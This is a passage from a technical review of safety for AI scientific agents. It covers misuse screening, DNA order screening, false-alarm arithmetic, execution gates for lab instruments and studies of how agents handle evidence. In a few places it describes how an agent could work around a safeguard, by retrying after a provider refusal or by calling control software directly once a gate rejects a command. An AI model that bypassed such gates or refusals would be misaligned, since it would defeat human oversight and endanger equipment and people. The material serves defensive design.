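| With the shared record of risk | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| With the check on the full history | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| With both | 92.5 | 93.0 |

Reading the history produced most of the gain in safe tool calls without increasing rejected requests. With both additions, the share of direct refusals rose by 5.9 percentage points and runs took 37 to 44% longer. For research that takes hours or days, this delay seems acceptable.

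The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. SafeScientist with GPT-4o made safe tool calls 81.2% of the time in this study, but at most 50.0% in the original one, so the two teams must have run or graded the tests differently. GPT-4o also graded safety. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores agreed fairly well with human scores in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81), but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62).

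In the biology example, a scientist looking for a treatment might make the same three requests, and an experiment on a harmless organism might not answer the scientist's question. The pattern in the request history therefore doesn't always reveal the purpose.

### Safeguards in the base model

The base model may have safeguards of its own. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run classifiers, separate models that monitor the conversation and block dangerous content. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers to block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, describes a monitor in which a fast classifier picks out content about biology and a slower reasoning model then checks whether it is dangerous. The following month, OpenAI announced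 a special access programme to give vetted life-science customers a less restricted model.

An agent built on such a model can therefore stop halfway through legitimate work. Its scaffold should treat a refusal differently from an ordinary error. Developers train agents to recover from failed calls, and an agent that tried to recover from a refusal would work against the safeguard without anyone intending it. It is safer for the scaffold to end the run and notify a person, who can apply for access if the work is legitimate.

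A specialised model running on a laboratory's own computers has no provider monitoring its conversations. A builder who chooses one for cost or confidentiality also becomes responsible for screening.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. These suppliers are a useful place to screen orders because they handle every order the same way, whether a person or an agent designed the sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to compare orders with known sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any matches, and the members also verify their customers.

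The legal requirements for screening have been unsettled. A 2024 White House framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the government to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. A laboratory should confirm the current rules with its biosafety office before it connects an agent to an ordering system.

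Customer verification works only if someone is accountable for the order. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to prepare the order and a named scientist to submit it. The scientist can then explain the purpose if the supplier asks, which an agent acting alone could not credibly do.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its screen catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The screen would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

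| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The chance that a flagged request is harmful is:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the people the screen flags have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms would need about 840 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

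The screen is still useful because it raises the proportion of harmful requests from 1 in 10,000 overall to about 1 in 106 among those it flags, which makes closer examination practical. A second screen could then check only the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain. However, ten harmful requests would get through instead of five.

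Two language models with similar training are likely to misjudge the same requests, so their errors are probably not independent. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the customer's identity or the institution's approval of the project, should help more than another model reading the same text.

Agents make false alarms worse because one task involves many tool calls. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and does so independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 calls is:

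1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

A monitor with a seemingly low error rate could therefore interrupt two runs in five. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would cut interruptions to about 5% of runs. The builder can also reserve the strictest check for the few calls that matter most, such as designing a sequence or placing an order, and check the rest with a quick lookup.

Whether the false alarms are justified depends on what happens after each one. In the example, the screen produces about 105 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. Delaying 105 scientists by five minutes is worthwhile to stop one harmful request, even if only a small fraction of such requests would ever have led to a serious attack. Permanently closing 105 scientists' accounts would do far more harm, mostly to people whose work involves toxins or infectious disease, including those developing treatments. This favours a quick human review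 and a route to appeal over automatic bans.

A test of a screen should therefore include many harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. SciMT-Safety, a benchmark that accompanied the SciGuard agent, scores systems on both refusing malicious requests and helping with harmless ones.

### Safeguards before autonomy

These are mostly checks that a developer adds to a working agent. In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should instead give risk control priority over autonomy, because more capable agents are harder to monitor and small laboratory errors can grow into serious hazards. They also argue that safety depends on what an agent does as well as what it writes, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

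Their proposal has three parts:

- Users and developers would need training and a licence or certificate, and institutions would audit how they use the agents.
- Developers would train models on how experts actually carry out research, with feedback on whole sequences of actions.
- Agents would have a limited set of actions, practise in simulations, and need approval from human experts before using critical tools.

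An agent would begin with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as it met safety targets.

The case for limiting actions is strong, and such limits extend Yao and colleagues' decision to leave dangerous actions out of A. Licensing is more doubtful. Tang and colleagues compare it to licensing drivers, but a driver needs a physical car on a public road, whereas people can run some agents privately on their own computers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that global enforcement would be difficult. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it contains no estimate of how much harm licences would prevent or how much research they would delay.

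Tang and colleagues recognise that thorough checks slow the work and that audits could expose confidential research. They suggest that outside auditors normally see only anonymised patterns of use and get detailed reports only for critical incidents. This protects unpublished ideas, but it could also hide a dangerous series of individually ordinary steps. The institution's own reviewers would need access to the full trajectory to find such a series.

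The amount of autonomy to delay should depend on what the agent can access. An agent that analyses public data on common cancers can reasonably start with light screening. An agent that can design and order biological sequences should have checks in place before its first order, and those checks should already have been tested on both harmless and harmful requests.

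## Stopping unsafe actions on laboratory equipment

Screening requests for misuse doesn't protect the equipment, because an agent asked to purify a harmless protein may still choose a centrifuge speed that breaks the rotor. Preventing this takes an execution gate between the model and the instrument.

### A checking tool or a gate

As with misuse screening, the scaffold should run the safety check on every command. If the check is only a tool that the model can call, the model may skip it or ignore its warnings. The check also needs the current state of the equipment, such as the contents of each vessel. This information should come from the instruments and the check's own records, because the model's account may be wrong.

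The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, already runs several agents. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises similar facilities never to rely on an agent to respect physical limits. The instrument's built-in software or control software should enforce them or, failing that, the code of the tools the agent calls. These checks should also reject commands to an instrument that is already busy, and an operator should be able to take over at any time.

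A gate works only if the agent has no other route to the instrument. If a command is rejected, an agent that can run Python on the instrument's computer might call the control software directly to finish its task. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, closed off such routes in a Duke University laboratory that traps single charged atoms and molecules. The agent can connect only to the gate, and each command needs a token that authorises that exact command. The gate issues the token if every setting stays within limits in a simulation. Otherwise it blocks the command, and a person can decide whether to authorise it.

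### How BioProAgent works

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioProAgent*, describe an agent that turns a biologist's request into commands for automated instruments. Like CRISPR-GPT, it uses a state machine, but here the stages control checking and correction:

1. **Draft.** The model writes the protocol in ordinary language.
2. **Scientific review.** A language model looks for problems such as missing controls. If it finds any, the first model has to revise the draft.
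3. **Code.** The model converts the approved draft into commands with specific instruments, materials and settings.
4. **Rule check.** An ordinary program compares every command with a registry of 22 instruments and their limits.
5. **Correction.** If a command fails, the state machine sends the model back to fix the code, and the rule check runs again.

The registry includes ranges, such as 500 to 15,000 g for a centrifuge, and rules about the situation. For example, a well must contain more liquid than the pipette is about to draw from it. The rule check combines all of these into one result for a protocol P:

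pass(P) = ∏ Check(command, limit)

The product includes a check of every command against every limit on its instrument. Each check equals 1 if the command is within the limit and 0 if it isn't, so a single violation makes the product 0 and none of the commands run.

In one example, the model specified a 15-minute spin at 25,000 times the force of gravity (g) on a rotor limited to 15,000 g. The rule check returned an error that included the limit, and the model lowered the speed to 15,000 g.

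The new command is safe for the rotor but may harm the experiment. Particles take longer to settle at a lower force, so a spin that needs 15 minutes at 25,000 g needs about 25 minutes at 15,000 g. The corrected command still specifies 15 minutes, so it could leave some material unsettled. The rule check can't detect this because both values are within limits, and the scientific review has already finished. A builder could fix this by repeating the review whenever a correction changes a setting that affects the result.

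Another correction replaced "new_plate", which didn't exist, with "plate_1". The rule check could confirm that plate_1 was in the registry, but not that it held the right sample.

### BioProAgent against ReAct

Liu and colleagues compared BioProAgent with three general agents: ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT (an early open-source agent that sets its own subtasks). All four used Gemini 3 Flash as the base model and had the same tools, including the rule check. The researchers prompted the general agents to use the rule check and not to finish until their code passed.

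The table shows results on 41 short experiments in synthetic biology, with two models prompted directly for comparison. A language model judged whether the settings were accurate.

| System | Compliance with physical limits (%) | Accuracy of settings (%) | Overall code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 99.5 | 29.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 99.6 | 28.7 | 57.6 |
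| ReAct | 21.0 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Reflexion | 53.4 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| AutoGPT | 91.1 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| BioProAgent | 95.6 | 61.0 | 65.3 |

ReAct often failed to call the rule check despite the instruction. This is the practical difference between a tool and a gate.

The team also gave the agents 30 programs with deliberate faults, such as an excessive speed, a material that didn't exist, or a step that added liquid to a sealed plate. BioProAgent corrected 27 of them (90%), and the general agents corrected none. A modified ReAct agent that could not stop until its code passed also corrected none and got stuck in a loop every time.

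Liu and colleagues attribute the loops to long instrument files that overwhelmed the model's context. BioProAgent replaces these files with short names in the model's context and restores the details before execution. The comparison therefore tests its memory system as well as its state machine.

The modified ReAct agent's failures would not have damaged anything, because a gate that blocks bad commands would have stopped all its faulty programs. The agent would still need some way to write good commands.

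### What the compliance scores mean

Compliance in these tests is a penalty score, not the share of commands that were safe. A protocol starts at 100%, loses 20 points for each serious violation and 5 for each warning, and can't go below zero. An average of 95.6% could mean one serious violation in every four or five protocols, or an average of nearly one warning per protocol.

On nine long protocols, Reflexion scored 0% because it put conversational text, such as apologies, into its code, which the rule check couldn't read. ReAct, which scored 21.0%, sometimes filled its context and stopped without writing any code. Unreadable or missing code would not run, so ReAct's low score is weak evidence that it would send dangerous commands to an instrument.

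A high score for following the rules can also be misleading. The models prompted directly scored about 99% because they wrote simple code that broke few rules, but the code's settings were less than 30% accurate. On the overall score, which also covers the order of steps and the format, GPT-4o without an agent did better than AutoGPT and came within about 6 points of BioProAgent.

Removing parts of BioProAgent gives a better idea of which ones helped. On the short experiments, compliance fell to 4.9% without the state machine, but only to 90.2% without the two verifiers and 88.9% without the search for background knowledge. On ordinary tasks, then, BioProAgent seems to have benefited mostly from moving from draft to code in an orderly way. The verifiers mattered more for the faulty programs, where compliance without them was 78.2%, the same as if the agent had left the faults alone.

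Stronger models may not need the forced correction. When prompted directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode corrected 28 of the 30 faulty programs. Inside BioProAgent it corrected the same number but took 1,313 seconds on average instead of 196. Its success rate on the long protocols also fell from 100% to 55.6%, apparently because its lengthy reasoning filled the context. The paper defines success as perfect compliance but reports 100% success for a version of BioProAgent with 95.0% average compliance, so these success rates probably reflect a looser standard.

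Even so, a model that leaves two faults in 30 still needs a gate to block unsafe commands. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, recommends designing on the assumption that models will always make errors, rather than waiting for better models to eliminate them. That seems right for equipment that one bad command can destroy.

All the tests of BioProAgent were simulations, with no blocked pipettes or badly calibrated sensors, so the results don't show that it would be safe in a real laboratory. Liu and colleagues say the risk of an unsafe command is close to zero only if the registry covers every physical limit and each name refers to the right item. People have to add custom equipment by hand and can forget a requirement. If the registry listed a rotor's top speed but not the need to balance the tubes, BioProAgent could approve a damaging spin well below that speed.

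### Turning written rules into checks

Most laboratories already have safety rules, but in manuals that a program can't enforce. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to translate such rules into a fixed set of fields. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, becomes:

- **Type of hazard:** incompatible chemicals
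- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- **Actions covered:** pour, transfer and mix
- **Condition:** the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block

An ordinary program turns these fields into a monitor that checks each proposed robot action and can allow, change or block it. The language model finishes its translation before the robot starts, so a person has a chance to find any errors in it beforehand.

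The paper's main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors built by an untrained translator to 23.8% with monitors built by the finished one. This result doesn't compare a guarded robot with an unguarded one.

In a more informative test on 100 prepared scenarios, LabGuard's monitors caught 41 of the 70 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 safe ones. Seven of the unsafe scenarios counted as caught even with no guard, so the monitors' own contribution was smaller than 41. When human annotators had checked the translations, the monitors caught 54 unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones. The 16 unsafe scenarios they still missed involved hazards for which LabGuard has no type of check, such as a reaction that gives off heat.

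Better translation would therefore help, but the system would still miss almost a quarter of the unsafe scenarios. For rules from an unfamiliar source, LabGuard reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time, though some mismatches were equivalent wordings. A laboratory with a few hundred rules could reasonably have a safety officer check each translation once. All of LabGuard's tests took place in simulation.

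### Checking the current state of a real bench

Some hazards depend on what has already happened. A command to pick up a pH meter is harmless unless the robot's only gripper is holding a test tube. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, built a three-layer gate to check commands for a real robot arm that prepares solutions. The first layer checks that the command is well formed, the second that it fits the stage of the experiment, and the third that it is physically possible. If a command fails any check, the arm stays still and the agent receives the reason.

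The team compared several agents on adjusting a solution to pH 5. ReAct succeeded with all three base models, and the gate stopped five of its commands. LabEvolver, which also keeps lessons from earlier experiments, succeeded with two commands stopped. Without those lessons, the same system had 18 commands stopped, 15 of them with one weaker model. The lessons apparently led to better proposals, but with so few runs the difference from ReAct could be chance. The comparison had no version without the gate, so it doesn't show how many accidents the gate prevented.

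LabEvolver monitors the bench with a camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. If the camera misses a beaker, the gate will check the arm's next movement without accounting for that beaker. People also wrote the rules, so an unfamiliar type of failure could get past all three layers.

### Rehearsing commands in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software copy of a physical system that stays up to date as the system changes. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a digital twin of a liquid-handling robot. The twin tracks the volume in each well, the supply of pipette tips and the position of every lid. Before a block of commands can run on the robot, VERID tests the block on a copy of the twin. It can reject a block that would draw from an empty well, overfill a plate or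 pipette through a lid.

The team ran VERID on a real Hamilton robot with food dye and water. In one experiment, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips and kept the eighth out of the trough.

Readings from the eighth tip later came out 28 to 47% lower than expected. The tip looked faulty, but the agent ran further tests and found that it was delivering the right amount. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which added about 41% to what they delivered. The simulation had not predicted this because it tracked volumes but did not model the film of liquid that stays on a tip.

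It also missed a problem in a series of dilutions. The robot was pipetting at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so most steps diluted the dye by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. The agent noticed the discrepancy, but a person found the cause by watching a video of the wells. Neither problem endangered the robot, but both would have produced misleading data.

Other systems have also tested real experiments in simulation first. According to *PRISM* (2026), most digital twins in laboratory automation record or monitor experiments rather than test them beforehand. PRISM refines a protocol in a simulation that can detect collisions, and its developers then ran a DNA-measuring protocol in an automated laboratory.

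Simulation can miss unsafe commands when a script makes decisions during the experiment. The Duke gate simulates each script with one fixed set of measurements. Its simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so the simulation never reaches commands that depend on a higher count. Similarly, the script for identifying the unknown metal ion heats the sample only if a white precipitate forms. If the simulation always reported no precipitate, it would approve the script without checking the heating temperature.

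Wang and colleagues therefore restrict automatic approval to scripts whose hardware commands don't depend on measurements taken partway through. This suited their calibration work, in which the agent ran a fixed script, read the results and wrote another. A ReAct loop with one physical action per turn avoids the problem similarly, because the gate can check each command after the previous result is known, but it requires more calls to the model.

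### Fixed limits and human approval

Simple limits can be enough for some equipment. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operated a real X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source. The agent's tools reject settings outside a fixed range, such as a motor position that is too far out, and return an error so the agent can try again. Users can also require human approval before any tool runs, and this is on by default for tools that execute code. The code can run in a container, a closed-off part of the computer with restricted access to files and the network.

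EAA is more lenient about the order of steps. If the agent departs from the expected order while focusing the microscope, the program gives a warning but lets it continue. In one run, the agent repeated a scan because the first had shown no clear peak, a sensible decision that a strict rule would have blocked. Warnings are enough when a mistake would waste only a few minutes, but limits that protect the equipment should be absolute.

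Range checks don't prevent every collision. Two motors can each be within range and still bring two parts of the instrument into contact, unless someone has written a rule for the combination. The EAA demonstrations also don't measure how often the limits stopped a harmful command.

*APEXA* (2026) describes another agent for X-ray experiments, in which five fixed checks run before any motor command. They cover the motor's position and speed, how long it runs, and any single movement of more than half its range. The developers tested the checks with four base models on a simulated controller to confirm that they worked the same way with each. With checks like these, a builder can replace the model without rewriting the limits.

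Human approval can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if the person has time to think about each request. A scientist who has to approve hundreds of small motor movements will probably stop reading the requests. The Duke laboratory requires approval only for sensitive commands and for commands to instruments that its simulation doesn't cover. Its gate always rejects commands to the oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that releases atoms into the trap.

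### Checking the protocol as text

None of these limits check whether a step makes sense for the experiment. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find steps that don't. It takes the scientist's request and the whole written protocol as input, then estimates the chance that each step is wrong. In principle, it could flag a spin that is too short for its purpose, an error that a speed limit would not catch.

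On 2,649 test protocols, BioPRM flagged 70% of the faulty steps and 1.6% of the correct ones. It did worst on steps that relied on something earlier steps had not done, such as using a solution nobody had prepared. It caught and correctly labelled only 49% of these. The protocols had at most seven steps, and language models had created the faulty versions, so real mistakes in long protocols could be harder to find.

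A checker that misses 30% of known faults is too unreliable to control equipment. It also reads only text, so it can't detect an empty bottle or a worn rotor. Shao and colleagues intend it to support expert review. It could serve like the scientific review in BioProAgent, flagging doubtful steps for a biologist before the model writes any commands, but a fixed rule check would still be needed afterward.

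### After the gate blocks a command

The modified ReAct agent looped on every faulty program, so a gate must be designed to handle repeated failure. The gate should return the specific reason for each rejection, and the scaffold should stop the agent after a set number of attempts and call a person.

Stopping an experiment partway can be dangerous. If the agent stops while a reaction is heating, the heater may stay on, and a gate that blocks every command after a fault could also block the command to turn it off. Each instrument therefore needs a safe state, such as heater off and stirrer on, that either the control software or the operator can put it in without the agent. A chemist should choose this state before the run begins, because it depends on the experiment. Some reactions become more dangerous when cooling or stirring stops.

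## Testing a scientific agent and finding out why it fails

An agent can pass every safety check and still reach the wrong conclusion. The cause might be a tool, the base model or the scaffold, and an overall score won't show which. A test that can separate them works like this:

1. Keep the tools, their descriptions and the number of steps the same throughout, so that nobody mistakes a better database for better reasoning.
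2. Run each base model in each scaffold.
3. Score the subtasks as well as the final answer. In the cation run, these could be choosing a useful reagent, reading the result correctly and ruling out the other candidates.
4. Repeat each task several times.
5. Read a sample of the trajectories, including successful ones.

Successful runs are worth reading because an agent can score well despite making many errors. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) is a collection of agent trajectories from fields such as drug discovery and genomics. Three models succeeded on 84 to 89% of the tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 made 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4. It evidently recovered from many of them, but errors that do little harm in a simulation could waste a lot of sample in a laboratory.

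Programs should grade whatever they can check. If a language model has to grade the rest, an expert should regrade a sample, because ChemCrow's GPT-4 grader gave higher scores to fluent answers with faulty chemistry.

### The Corral experiments

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in their Corral framework, on tasks from eight scientific domains.

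Four domains mostly require the agent to carry out a known workflow: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict material properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. Three others require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden resistor network. Planning a synthesis falls in between. The ion task is a harder version of the cation run, with sometimes 15 or more candidate ions and a limited volume of sample.

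The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in a ReAct scaffold with text actions and in one with structured tool calls. Agents did well on guided workflows and much worse on tasks involving hypotheses. The best combination of model and scaffold scored 0.60 out of 1 on the easiest ion tasks and 0.28 on the hardest. In both scaffolds, agents were better at retrieving information and executing steps than at reasoning and checking results.

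To explain the scores, the team gave each model a quiz on every domain, with 20 to 29 of the questions testing reasoning. They then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the quiz results, the domain and difficulty, the scaffold, and the detail in the tool descriptions. Of the variance the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. An appendix instead gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning combined. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model determines performance and that the scaffold hardly matters.

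The 41.4% probably measures the effect of using a better model more than the effect of reasoning itself. The analysis estimated the effects of knowledge and reasoning separately for each domain and difficulty level, but each estimate was based on only three models, too few to distinguish good reasoning from the other advantages of a stronger model.

### Does the scaffold matter?

The scaffold's 1.5% is low partly because the two scaffolds ran nearly the same loop. Both kept a simple running history, and neither had a planner, a critic or a second agent. The statistical model also assumed that each scaffold had the same effect on all three base models, which hides a large difference between the base models. The table averages the published scores over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty.

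| Base model | ReAct | Structured calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS is clearly worse than GPT-4o with ReAct and clearly better with structured calls. When building surfaces, it scored 0 with ReAct and 1.00 with structured calls. Malformed replies, such as invalid JSON or a missing closing tag, affected 41% of its trajectories, and the team deliberately added no repair step. A developer who saw only the ReAct score might replace the model when the problem was the format.

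*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to detect this by dividing the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction, and repeated runs. The interaction shows whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. Applied to the six averages in the table, the method attributes about 77% of the variation to the model, 5% to the scaffold and 18% to the interaction, so the choice of scaffold also matters.

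Claude did better with ReAct on the tasks that required hypotheses, averaging 0.48 against 0.37 with structured calls. Human readers marked 240 planning statements in its ReAct runs and 34 in its structured ones, so the written thoughts may have helped. With five attempts at each task, some of the gap could be chance.

Shares of variance also depend on what a study compares. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three strong open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The models were similar in ability, so the model's small share does not mean that the choice of model is unimportant in general.

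In other tests, the scaffold mattered a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 68% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on a customer-service test. GPT-4o scored 27 percentage points lower with ReAct than with tool calling, but the gap was only four tasks out of 15.

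*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were across scaffolds. The similarity ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing published research. The paper recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to judge the model itself. A laboratory that has already chosen its scaffold can test the combination of model and scaffold it will use.

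The tools are worth checking before changing either one. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, which describes an earlier, four-domain version of Corral, reports that success depended much more on how well the tools fitted the task than on whether the agent used ReAct or tool calling.

### How the agents handled evidence

The Corral team also studied how agents reached their answers. This part covers only ReAct runs, because these contain explicit reasoning steps.

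Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the trajectories in two passes. In the first, it marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment, and quoted the words that supported each label. In the second, it linked the labelled items, for example a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The analysis then searched the resulting networks for predefined patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to anything later, and a hypothesis counted as untested if it had no link to a test.

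The main results were:

- In 68% of trajectories, the agent ignored evidence at least once.
- In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested.
- In 26%, it changed a belief because of evidence against it.
- In 7%, it used several independent tests of one hypothesis.

In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It retrieved a list of 20 possible structures that included the right one, then guessed at others without going through the list. In another run, it proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the real one had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later blamed the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

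The team used software to confirm that each link joined two existing labels of a permitted kind, and to flag quotations that didn't match the text. Two experts revised the instructions, using 50 trajectories, until they were satisfied with the results. Three experts then reviewed 25 trajectories. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with Claude 95.7%.

These checks support the labels and links that Claude added, but they are weaker evidence about the links it failed to add. This matters because evidence was counted as "ignored" when a link was missing. Claude was instructed to leave out a link if it was uncertain. It also read only 20 messages at a time, so it could have missed a case where the agent used a result much later. Both would overstate how often agents ignored evidence.

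The 68% also depends on the length of the run. An agent that uses each result 95% of the time will ignore at least one of 20 results in 64% of its runs:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models, ignored evidence in 81% of its trajectories, while GPT-OSS did so in only 35%. Claude also made the most tool calls. Some results, such as a routine list of files, need no follow-up.

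The 26% is a share of all trajectories, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it, so it is not the share of contradictions that led the agent to change its hypothesis. A more direct measure is how often the agent left a contradiction unresolved, which happened in 23% of Claude's trajectories, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's.

The paper's figures also conflict in places. In one table, Claude revises a belief in response to evidence in 41% of trajectories, but the text of the same appendix gives 4%. The exact rates are therefore questionable, but the examples leave little doubt that the failure is real. Two experts who read 773 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude also found serious problems without the automatic labels. The faults they marked most often were repeated tool calls that used no new information and reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion.

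### Giving the agent part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues then tested whether better context would help. They took tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time and started new attempts with part of an earlier run already in the context. They included either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The program reran the tool calls from those steps so that the state of the equipment or simulation matched the context.

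Giving the agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate at predicting material properties. They improved at identifying molecules or ions and at planning syntheses only when they received nearly the whole run.

The team takes this as evidence that better scaffolds can't repair the reasoning, and argues for training models on the reasoning process itself. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because neither early steps nor a nearly complete run teaches the agent a better way to weigh evidence. Most agents would take early steps such as measuring the pH anyway, and a nearly complete run may already contain the decisive result.

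Failed runs had a clearer effect. When an agent was given nearly all of a failed run, its success rate in identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less. A scaffold should therefore restart a failed identification with a fresh context, perhaps adding a short note about what went wrong, as Reflexion does.

### Whether newer models do better

Much stronger models have since replaced the three that Corral tested, and nobody appears to have published the same analysis of the newer models. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that agents built on reasoning models have yet to be tested, although GPT-OSS already writes reasoning before its answers.

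Related tests suggest that current models differ widely in how well they support their claims with evidence. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), agents investigated environments with altered laws of physics and reported their findings. A language model judged whether each agent's own experiments justified every claim in its report. GPT-6 Astra's reports met this standard 97.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 5's never did. But the two models identified the laws correctly at similar rates, 19.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 16.7% for Claude Opus 5. Language models therefore don't inevitably ignore evidence, but heeding it doesn't guarantee that they will discover the law.

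*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models can calculate exactly how much each piece of data should change a hypothesis's probability, and stay consistent over ten or more pieces. This rules out poor arithmetic as an explanation for why agents fail. An agent running experiments also has to notice that a result bears on its hypothesis, which seems to be harder. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on experimental data from chemistry, biology and materials science and found them unreliable, even with access to tools. It attributes the failures to poor use of evidence as well as gaps in knowledge.

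*AbductionBench* (2026) reported that, across three models, right and wrong answers came from reasoning of almost the same style. In the successful runs, the model took account of more of the observations (72%, against 61% in the unsuccessful runs) and compared the candidate answers more thoroughly. When reading a trajectory, it is therefore more useful to list the plausible answers and check which observation, if any, ruled out each one than to judge whether the thoughts sound scientific.

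*Position* (2026) proposes scoring agents on whether they revise a claim or explain the data away when their own results contradict it. A builder can test this by including a sample whose obvious identification is wrong.

A scaffold can also require the agent to track its hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold that records each hypothesis with a probability and attaches the evidence for or against it. One hypothesis started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 as results came in. But the method depended on the base model. In one run with a less capable model, the agent ran its calculations but never attached the results to any of its three hypotheses, then abandoned them all.

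### How often a success repeats

A laboratory usually needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is:

pᵏ

At 80%, the chance of five in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

An average over several tasks can't reveal this figure. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds 60% of the time on another. Its average is also 80%, but the average chance of five successes in a row is:

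(1⁵ + 0.6⁵) ÷ 2 = 54%

If the agent instead always succeeds on four out of five tasks and always fails on the other, its average is still 80%, and it also succeeds five times in a row on 80% of the tasks. Retrying may help an agent that fails occasionally, but one that fails the same task every time probably needs a new tool or more knowledge.

In Corral, the chance that an agent succeeded on every attempt at identifying molecules and ions fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Moderate success rates would produce this fall. An agent with a 55% success rate on every task would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all of its first five attempts. The experiment also left out tasks that the agents always solved, and including them would have raised the figure. The low figure is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to run such an agent unsupervised.

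By the same arithmetic, a few good runs prove little. An agent with a true success rate of 55% has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To rule out a success rate below 90% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure. That many runs may be practical for a data analysis but rarely for a synthesis, so testers will often have to simulate most of the repeats.

### Operating laboratory instruments

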